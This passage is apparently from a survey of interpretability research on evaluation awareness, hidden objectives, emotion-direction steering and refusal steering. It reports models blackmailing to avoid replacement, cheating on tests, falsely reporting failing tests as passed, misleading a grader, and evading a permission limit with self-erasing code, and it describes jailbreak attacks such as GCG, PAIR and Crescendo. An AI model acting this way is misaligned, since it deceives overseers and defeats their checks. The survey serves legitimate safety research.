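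To measure this systematically, researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model judge whether the description at each token referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. This rule could easily cause false alarms, since it would flag about 40% of transcripts if each description independently had a 1% chance of wrongly referring to a test. In practice, it flagged only 2 of 50 real programming sessions inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing tests.

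The researchers compared this with 16 tests of safety and ability. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten tests, and on seven of those Opus never mentioned being tested. Some descriptions from a well-known programming benchmark included the benchmark's name. Opus mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test, where the NLA detected less awareness than Opus stated. Responses were thousands of tokens long, so the 50 sampled tokens probably did not include the few sentences about testing. Descriptions of tokens right beside such sentences also did not reveal the awareness.

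Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers tried to change it and checked whether the readings changed too. On six tests, steering Opus towards a direction representing being tested increased the measured awareness, and steering away reduced it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may partly have been describing the added vector.

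Changing the prompts avoids that problem. Claude rewrote the questions in 11 tests to sound like ordinary requests, for instance by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons, since a reading of 20% does not mean the model is 20% sure it is being tested.

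### The hidden objective again

For the auditing game with the planted objective, the researchers trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the documents about reward-model biases. They gave these tools to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the agent had no access to the training data, it could find the root cause with the NLA, but the SAE did not reliably help. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting chocolate to the other biases. The NLA described such behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases, most often at the token that opens the assistant's reply.

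The result depended on the choice of layer. An NLA trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The AV also began as a copy of the modified model, so it had already learned from the documents. Its description may have come partly from that training rather than entirely from the activation. The clue may still be useful to an auditor, but the description is weaker evidence of what the audited model represented at that moment.

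How much the NLA helped depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the documents, they did well without any internal tools and the NLA gave no benefit. When they could search the data from every stage, they looked mainly in the later stages and did worse, and the NLA raised their success rate. It did not significantly increase the number of separate biases that agents found.

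### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a royal chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names, quotations and other details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

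The AR can help to sort true claims from false ones, but only weakly. Deleting a true claim from a description usually worsened the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge whether an individual claim was true. All of these checks used claims about the text, which readers can compare with the text, so they do not show how often the NLA invents something about the model's reasoning, such as a suspicion or an intention.

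For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the descriptions as hypotheses and look for other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had assumed the user was a Russian speaker long before it switched languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some with questions translated into English but answers left in the original language.

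In another case, Opus calculated a sum as 491 and gave that answer, although a rigged calculator had returned 492. The NLA's output mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer. An attribution graph, which traces how active features influence one another and the output, showed that Opus relied more on the answer it had already worked out than on the calculator's. The researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

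### Free text or a fixed list of features

An SAE can detect only the features in its dictionary. If the dictionary has no feature for "this is a safety test", an auditor has to infer the idea from features for fakery, fiction and AI safety. An NLA can combine familiar concepts into a new statement and distinguish a test from a work of fiction. In principle, it can also use information that activations do not store as directions.

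The same freedom makes the AV's output harder to trust. A simple calculation on the activation determines whether an SAE feature fires, so a researcher can check its strength, look up other texts that activate it and suppress it. Even if the feature's label is wrong, its strength is still a measured property of the activation. The AV is an entire language model, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence, or whether the AV inferred something that was not there. It might also be unable to put some information into words.

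NLAs also require a lot of compute. Training one for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and explaining a single token means generating about 500 more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider NLAs impractical for checking every token of a large training run, whereas SAEs and linear probes might scale that far.

### Internal evidence in the system cards of 2026

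Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, used both methods. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that part of the system card, researchers trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find features that affected its actions. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* reports internal signs of evaluation awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, including some where the model wrote nothing about being tested.

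The NLA also suggested that Mythos Preview may have been reasoning about grading. Researchers told the model to complete a programming task without macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. Anyone reading the program could see that the model had used a macro, but the evidence for its motive came from the NLA, and nobody can check a motive against the text.

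Later system cards report more awareness of being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely separate tests from real use, but saw only modest effects on behaviour. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant awareness of tests and grading, which the model did not always state. Interpretability work also indicated that the model recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressions while taking them.

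Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, followed in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that they more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic assessed the models using interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

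cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how the internal measurement for Mythos 5.2 worked. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge rated the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the internal readings connected awareness with a specific choice the model had made. Mythos 5.2 reached this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

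cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. This is an important gap. A judge who connects an internal reading with a choice is interpreting the transcript. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment changed the internal state and measured what the model then did, which is more direct evidence of an effect, despite its own uncertainties.

A small outside experiment suggests that the effect may be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming honeypot to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it measured the effect of announcing a test, not of an unspoken suspicion.

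### Goodfire's assessment inside OpenAI

All of these system cards rely on developers examining their own models. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with three outside evaluation groups, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and with the interpretability company Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment. Following a model through training could help show when a feature for testing or deception first affects its behaviour, which examining only the finished model does not show.

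The assessment's independence is less clear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of that promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, because nobody has defined the "deep access" it will receive.

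IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* repeats The Information's report that OpenAI had earlier explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but reached no deal. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI as telling the American broadcaster NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Goodfire intends to publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

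## Desperation, blackmail and features that look alike but act differently

A model may act differently under pressure from a scenario, just as it can when it suspects the scenario is staged. Anthropic's blackmail test applies such pressure. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a version in which the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an extramarital affair. Alex could threaten to reveal the affair unless the officer cancels the plan.

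The April 2026 study examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions internally and whether these representations influence its behaviour. Anthropic stresses that the results do not show whether the model feels anything.

### Computing an emotion direction

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories whose characters experience each one. They then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and computed one direction per emotion, which they call an emotion vector. They did not search a dictionary of learned features to find these vectors.

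van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, reconstructed the calculation for two small open-weight models, with nine stories for each emotion. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of an emotion's stories to get a vector $u_e$. This average also reflects things that have nothing to do with emotion, such as grammar. To remove them, the researchers ran 40 neutral texts through the model and found the perpendicular directions $p_1, \dots, p_K$, each of length 1, that together account for half of the variation among those texts. They then subtracted the part of $u_e$ that lies along these directions:

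$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

If the average for "desperate" is (3, 4) and the only neutral direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

An emotion direction is a supervised direction, closer to a contrast direction than to an SAE feature. Unlike an SAE feature, which is exactly zero on most tokens, an emotion direction gives a positive or negative value for every activation. The 171 directions are also not trained to reconstruct activations, so there is no reconstruction error to measure how much they leave out.

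As with a contrast direction, anything else the stories have in common also affects the direction. Stories about desperate people probably contain many deadlines and few good options, so the "desperate" direction may partly represent those. Anthropic checked that the directions respond to more than emotional words by changing one number in a prompt. As the dose of the painkiller Tylenol that a user reported taking increased, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell.

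van der Ben and colleagues found that some of the structure carries over to other models. In both of theirs, the main difference among the emotion vectors matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 for Sonnet 4.5. The match with ratings of arousal, meaning how agitated or excited an emotion is, depended on the stories. It never exceeded 0.21 with stories by one of the models but reached 0.45 with stories by the other. The researchers did not steer with their vectors, so they did not test the effects on behaviour.

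### Raising and lowering desperation

Anthropic ran the blackmail experiments on an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The released model rarely blackmails anyone in this test. The "desperate" direction first became active as the snapshot read emails in which the officer begged a colleague to keep quiet about the affair. It became active again as the snapshot wrote its response, and spiked when the snapshot reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. Its activation returned to normal once the snapshot went back to sending ordinary emails.

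Across a set of similar scenarios, the unsteered snapshot chose blackmail 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила «эмоциональные векторы» в Claude и научилась управлять ими*, a Russian news report. The rate fell to 0% when the researchers steered against "desperate" or towards "calm" at a strength of 0.05, according to the forum post *Registering a prediction based on Anthropic's emotions paper*. Steering against "desperate" therefore prevented blackmail that the snapshot would otherwise have committed.

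Moderate steering towards "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A test that counted only blackmail would score this as an improvement. Not all unpleasant emotions push the model towards misconduct. Steering against "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it made the model less hesitant.

### Cheating without visible distress

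The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one task, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The reading for "desperate" rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed.

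Steering again changed the behaviour. The Insider reports that the rate of cheating rose from 5% to 70% as the researchers strengthened "desperate". Steering towards "calm" reduced the rate.

When the researchers steered against "calm", the model cheated more and wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but the model's written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, so someone checking only the text for signs of distress would have missed these cases.

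This is weaker evidence about unsteered models, because the researchers added the direction themselves and may have bypassed whatever normally produces both the internal state and its expression in the text. The experiment shows that the direction can influence behaviour without emotional language appearing in the text, but not how often this happens naturally.

### Desperation as an early warning

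Anthropic proposes monitoring such directions during training and use. A spike in desperation or panic could trigger closer checks on a model's output. Because desperation can arise in many situations, tracking this one signal might reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to watch for.

One difficulty is that the direction tracks whichever emotion matters most to the text at that moment, which may not be the assistant's. It responded to the officer's pleading emails and would presumably respond to a desperate customer too.

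*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, November 2026) tested the idea more directly. It computed a "task badness" direction from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating, and tracked it while the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B worked on a programming task with contradictory tests. Over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test, the projection onto this direction rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

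An alarm with a fixed threshold would still have worked badly, because in 73% of the runs without cheating, the reading at some point reached the level at which other runs turned to cheating. The size of the rise within a run separated the two groups better, with a score of 0.77, where chance is 0.5. But in GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, high readings distinguished failing runs from successful ones but could not be used to predict which failing runs would end in cheating.

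Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also compared the direction with desperation. On a task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time, they subtracted several directions at the same moderate strength:

| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None, or a random direction | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Impossibility of the task | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Steering with desperation had a larger effect than steering with nostalgia, an unrelated emotion, but it was not the most effective way available to change the behaviour. Subtracting task badness at twice the strength ended the cheating, but for the wrong reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. A developer who looked only at the cheating rate would have mistaken this for a success. The moderate steering strength was about ten times the natural rise before cheating, so the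 natural rise probably explains only part of the unsteered behaviour.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) questions whether the directions represent emotions at all. The model may instead represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain or whether anyone is watching. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a direction computed from emotional stories would pick up part of that representation. On this view, steering with "desperate" works when the emotion and the situation occur together, and monitoring fails when they don't.

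Peiris supports this with findings from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, the model was trying to prove something unprovable. The reading for "desperate" rose during its honest attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial approach, and gave way to "hopeful" and "satisfied" as it presented an incorrect proof. This fits both a representation of having found a way forward and an emotion that depends on what the model expects rather than on the truth, so we cannot tell from this case which account is right. In another analysis, directions for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely and directions for unpleasant ones made them less likely, so a monitor that treated negative emotion in general as a danger sign would have been wrong there.

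The disagreement matters most for deliberate concealment. Mythos Preview once got around a limit on its permissions with code that then erased itself. SAE features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, but the system card reports no emotion readings for that episode, and Peiris proposes taking them. If they showed no change, a monitor based on emotions would miss some of the behaviour it was most needed to catch.

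### Two features for green

An emotion direction represents desperation with a single vector, but a dictionary may contain several features for it. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner studied how to choose between such features. Their report appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of short reports that Anthropic asks readers to treat as preliminary. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

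Their main example is a question about the colour of grass, to be answered in one word. Two features, A and B, have almost identical descriptions and are active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Both activate most strongly on code about the colour green, and the words they directly make more likely are nearly all forms of "green". Yet suppressing B changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing A changes nothing.

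The researchers explained the difference by looking at what each feature influences next. Features write to the residual stream, and later features read from it. In the simplest case, the direct influence of feature $i$ on a later feature $j$ is

$$V_{ij} = w_j \cdot d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds and $w_j$ holds the encoder weights of feature $j$. The product is the amount that each unit of feature $i$ adds to the input of feature $j$. A large value may still be unimportant if the two are never active on the same text. The researchers therefore used a score called TWERA, which weights each connection by how the two features are active together on ordinary text. Connections of this kind also make up attribution graphs, but TWERA summarises them over many texts instead of tracing one prompt.

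Feature A's strongest connections lead to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which specify colours on web pages using digits and letters. Feature B's strongest connections lead to features for naming colours in various languages, including one that makes the model say "green". This explains why only B affected the answer about grass. It also predicts that A should matter when the answer is a code. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green, suppressing A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This successful prediction about a new prompt is better evidence for the explanation than the original example, which the explanation was built to fit.

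To test the approach more widely, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that one, with different information each time. The score was the normalized rank of the correct feature,

$$\frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

where $r$ is its position and $n$ is the number of candidates. A correct feature in second place out of five scores 0.25. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

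| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating texts | 0.457 |
| Top activating texts and directly promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top activating texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when it saw only the activating texts, which labels are usually based on. Given all the information, including the features' connections, it would on average rank the correct feature in a group of five between second and third. The connections helped, but anyone who needs to know a feature's effect still has to steer with it. The researchers chose groups of features that looked alike, so the scores do not measure how well ordinary labels predict effects across a whole dictionary.

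### The desperation feature that caused blackmail

The same researchers found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 and tried them in the blackmail scenario. Haiku normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Steering towards one of the features made it resort to blackmail to protect itself, but none of the others had this effect.

The features' activating texts and promoted words did not show which one would be effective, but their connections to later features did. Only the effective feature led to later features for experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others led to features for discussing it. In one pair that the researchers compared closely, the ineffective feature was connected to descriptions of a willingness to act, and the effective one to acting on that willingness.

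This is a concrete example of the difference between representing deception and deceiving. Both kinds of feature can correctly be labelled "desperation", since both fire on text about it, but a monitor built on the wrong one might raise an alarm whenever a user discussed a desperate character. The emotion direction in Sonnet 4.5 may combine both kinds, because the stories used to derive it contain descriptions of desperation as well as desperate acts.

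As with the clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the result does not show that the feature is active when a model misbehaves unprompted. It is also uncertain whether desperation was what changed. When Haiku refused, it usually recognised that the scenario was a test, and steering could have weakened that recognition.

### When a label names only the occasion

Steering at a single strength can also miss some of a feature's effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, propose testing a feature over a grid. One axis is steering strength, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The other is what researchers steer with, which can be the feature alone, several features together or random directions that disturb the activations by the same amount.

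One of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's examples is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer", which fires most strongly when the model writes that, as an AI, it has no personal thoughts or emotions. They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and added different multiples of the feature's direction. For scale, activations on their prompts had an average length of about 1,577.

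| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the disclaimers disappeared and the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", which suggests that the feature does not simply produce disclaimers. The label correctly identifies the texts on which the feature normally fires, but not the effect of strengthening it. Similarly, moderate steering with Anthropic's "anger" direction increased blackmail, but strong steering replaced it with public exposure.

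Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge a weakness in their Qwen result. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavily repeated phrasing, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for endless loops flagged none of the 96 steered answers, so other steering studies using such checks may have overlooked similar damage.

The evidence is cleaner for a feature in Gemma 2 2B whose label describes disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Steering against it reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, but also raised the share written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text remained about as varied as usual. It is not known how often labels mislead in this way. A search through 50 Qwen features found no further convincing case, but it could easily have missed some because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the steering strengths that changed its style.

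Suppressing several features together can have effects that suppressing each one alone does not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features related to self-description and philosophy. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left answers to unrelated requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, intact. When they suppressed all three together at this setting, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. Suppressing five other groups of three features never produced this pattern, although it damaged the text in other ways.

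A test that removes one feature at a time can therefore miss what a group of features does together, and removing the group may disrupt tasks unrelated to the features' labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they suppressed three features at once to stop a lie. Some of the damage may come from the larger total change. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features broke 20.8% of answers to unrelated requests, while suppressing one feature by the same total amount broke 12.5%, a difference too small to be reliable in samples of 24.

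## Steering refusal in Phi-3 Mini and the cost to other abilities

Damage to unrelated answers matters more when steering is meant to make a product safer, because most users ask harmless questions. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this damage in Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. They clamped a feature to make the model refuse dangerous requests more often without retraining it. This worked, but the model also refused many more harmless requests and became much worse at mathematics and factual questions.

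### Finding a refusal feature

The researchers trained a top-k SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth of Phi-3 Mini's 32 layers. To find candidate features without labels, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. They kept the 52 features that fired on at least two tokens.

They then clamped each feature to 12 in turn and ran the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, some disguised as role play or hypothetical scenarios. Without steering, the model refused about 58% of the unsafe prompts in this sample. Feature 22373 raised the rate to 97% and feature 20528 to 84%. But 39 of the 52 features did not raise it, even though all of them had been active during a refusal.

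### Safer answers, more refusals and lower accuracy

O'Brien and colleagues chose feature 22373 for their main experiments. Besides Wild Guard, they used XSTest, which mixes plainly unsafe questions with safe ones that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" In the third safety test, Crescendo, GPT-4o plays an attacker who starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful request over as many as ten turns.

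Three other tests measured general ability. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. For comparison, the researchers tried a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to behave responsibly.

| Measure | Unchanged model | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
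|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 90.5% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
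| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At a steering strength of 12, the model refused nearly all the unsafe Wild Guard prompts but also more than two thirds of the safe ones. It solved fewer than half as many mathematics problems as it did without steering, and its MMLU score was not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

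The protection against Crescendo varied by topic. At 12, the success rate for Molotov cocktail instructions fell from 88% to 45%, but the rate for vaccine misinformation fell only from 22% to 17%. The comparison with the system prompt is unreliable on this test. An appendix gives an average success rate of 71.2%, not 29.4%, for what appears to be the same system prompt. O'Brien and colleagues cite how difficult it is to use a language model as the judge.

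### Is the damage special to refusal features?

The researchers found no cases of the steered model refusing to answer test questions, so refusals do not explain its lower accuracy. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than the unsteered one. Its accuracy fell in every group of subjects, including mathematics, and in high school world history it dropped from 81% to 27%. The SAE's reconstruction errors do not explain the drop either, because the model scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K when the researchers passed the activations through the SAE without clamping anything.

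To test whether the damage was specific to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues amplified feature 216, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the steered model attributed the characters to "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing", and when asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, it discussed Immanuel Kant. Amplifying this feature could reduce accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature. They conclude that the losses reflect a limitation of feature steering in general rather than a trade-off between safety and ability.

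The experiment shows that steering a feature unrelated to safety can cause this kind of damage, but not every feature causes as much. With the other refusal feature, 20528, at 12, the model refused 79.1% of unsafe Wild Guard prompts and 19.5% of safe ones, and still scored 76.9% on GSM8K.

The trade-off also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where it worsened sharply as steering strength increased. Steering one refusal feature at a strength of 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 60% to 80% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 61%. At a strength of 3, refusals rose by only two more percentage points, while GSM8K accuracy fell to 7%.

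### Milder and more selective steering

Weaker steering helped less but did little harm. At a strength of 1.5, the same Llama feature raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 73% and refusals of safe ones from 3% to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell by about two points, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly.

Weak steering was especially effective in Phi-3 Mini against GCG, an attack that adds a string of text optimised by an algorithm to make the model comply. Clamping both refusal features to 4 cut the attack's success rate from 54% to 13% without reducing GSM8K accuracy. The researchers suspect that such strings suppress refusal features, which clamping prevents. However, the researchers optimised the strings against the unsteered model, and an attacker with access to the steered model might find more effective ones. Weak steering did little against PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites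 the request in ordinary language. Setting feature 22373 to 4 reduced PAIR's success rate only from 91% to 87%, while setting it to 12 reduced the rate to 10%.

The researchers also tried steering only when a separate classifier judged a prompt unsafe. With feature 22373 set to 12, the model then refused 85.9% of unsafe Wild Guard prompts and 9.1% of safe ones. It scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K, close to its normal results. The team that created Wild Guard also made the classifier, so it may do worse on other prompts. A developer with such a classifier could simply block the prompts it flagged, and the experiment does not show what steering adds. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering on borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure.

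### Why one feature affects unrelated abilities

O'Brien and colleagues did not identify what caused the damage, but steering is likely to have side effects, partly because the directions in a dictionary overlap. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding the first at strength $\alpha$ also moves the activation by $\alpha c$ along the second.

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured these overlaps for 100 refusal-related features in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary. A feature's similarity averaged 0.39 with its nearest neighbour and 0.19 across its 50 nearest neighbours. Steering with such a feature at a strength of 10 would therefore move the activation about 3.9 along the nearest neighbour's direction and an average of 1.9 along each of the 50.

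The clamping strength may also fall outside the range in which the rest of the network normally operates. Clamping activates the feature even on tokens where it would normally be inactive, so later layers receive combinations of features that they rarely or never received in training. To stay closer to natural activity, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the encoder's value for feature 22373 instead of fixing it. Multiplying by 100 raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 21.6% to 32.8% and left accuracy almost unchanged, but multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU accuracy to 1.8%. The encoder must therefore have given the feature a nonzero value even on ordinary exam questions, because multiplying zero would have had no effect.

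Finally, many later components read the same residual stream. In Phi-3 Mini, 26 layers follow the one the researchers steered. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the effect of a small intervention on a later feature $j$ as

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla_h u_j \cdot d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction added at strength $\alpha$, $u_j$ is the strength of the later feature, and $\nabla_h u_j$ is its gradient with respect to the activation $h$. Every later feature whose gradient is not perpendicular to $d_f$ will change, whatever its label. For example, if later layers use one feature both to prepare a refusal and to choose the format of an answer, clamping that feature will affect both. The approximation becomes less accurate as the change grows, so it cannot predict the collapse at high strengths.

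### Predicting side effects before steering

Researchers usually discover side effects by steering with a feature and testing the model afterwards. In June 2026, Duan tried to predict them beforehand from properties of the feature, such as how crowded its surroundings are, how often it fires, which other features fire with it and how strongly its direction affects the next-token scores.

Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured two side effects, stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the next-token scores in the same direction across texts. Collateral spread is the number of later features that change by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the effect on the next-token scores. A statistical model trained on some of the features then predicted the results for others. The rank correlation between the predicted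 and measured numbers of later features disturbed was 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.61 in Pythia 70M, 0.56 in GPT-2 small and 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

Duan also used the predictions to select features and tested those features on new texts. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean had about a quarter less collateral spread than those predicted to be messy, but they were not significantly more stable. In Pythia, they did better only on stability. In GPT-2, they did better on both measures, although the evidence for collateral spread was weaker. In Gemma, they had only slightly less collateral spread.

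The most useful predictor also differed between models. In GPT-2 it was crowding, but for collateral spread in Llama and Pythia it was the direct effect on next-token scores, so researchers would have to refit the method for each model and dictionary. Duan added directions only at the last token, mostly at a strength of 1, and counted changes in other features rather than wrong answers. The method can help researchers choose between candidates, but nobody has shown that it would have predicted the fall in Phi-3 Mini's mathematics score.

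Khan and colleagues predicted how strongly they had to steer with a feature to raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features in more crowded surroundings needed less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and weaker correlations elsewhere. The neighbours of easily steered features also pointed more towards refusal, so steering probably worked partly by moving those neighbours too. This overlap could make a feature both easy to steer with and prone to side effects, but Khan and colleagues have not yet tested this.

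### AxBench and the replies to it

O'Brien and colleagues studied a few features in depth. For a broader comparison, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took the labels of 500 features from the Gemma Scope dictionaries at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. They then tried to make the models mention each concept while following an unrelated instruction. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

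$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a method gets no credit for inserting a concept if it ruins the answer.

The average scores over the four layers were 0.894 for prompting, 0.615 for LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights), 0.239 for contrast directions and 0.165 for SAE features. For every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

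Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automatic labels, which often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. So they also used labelled texts to choose the features that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. These features detected the concepts much better, but their steering score was slightly lower, at 0.157.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes an explanation. Some features mainly respond to patterns in the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature in layer 8 fired on the word "primary", but steering strongly with it made the model just repeat "school". Steering with a feature in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" could produce fluent sentences about hair.

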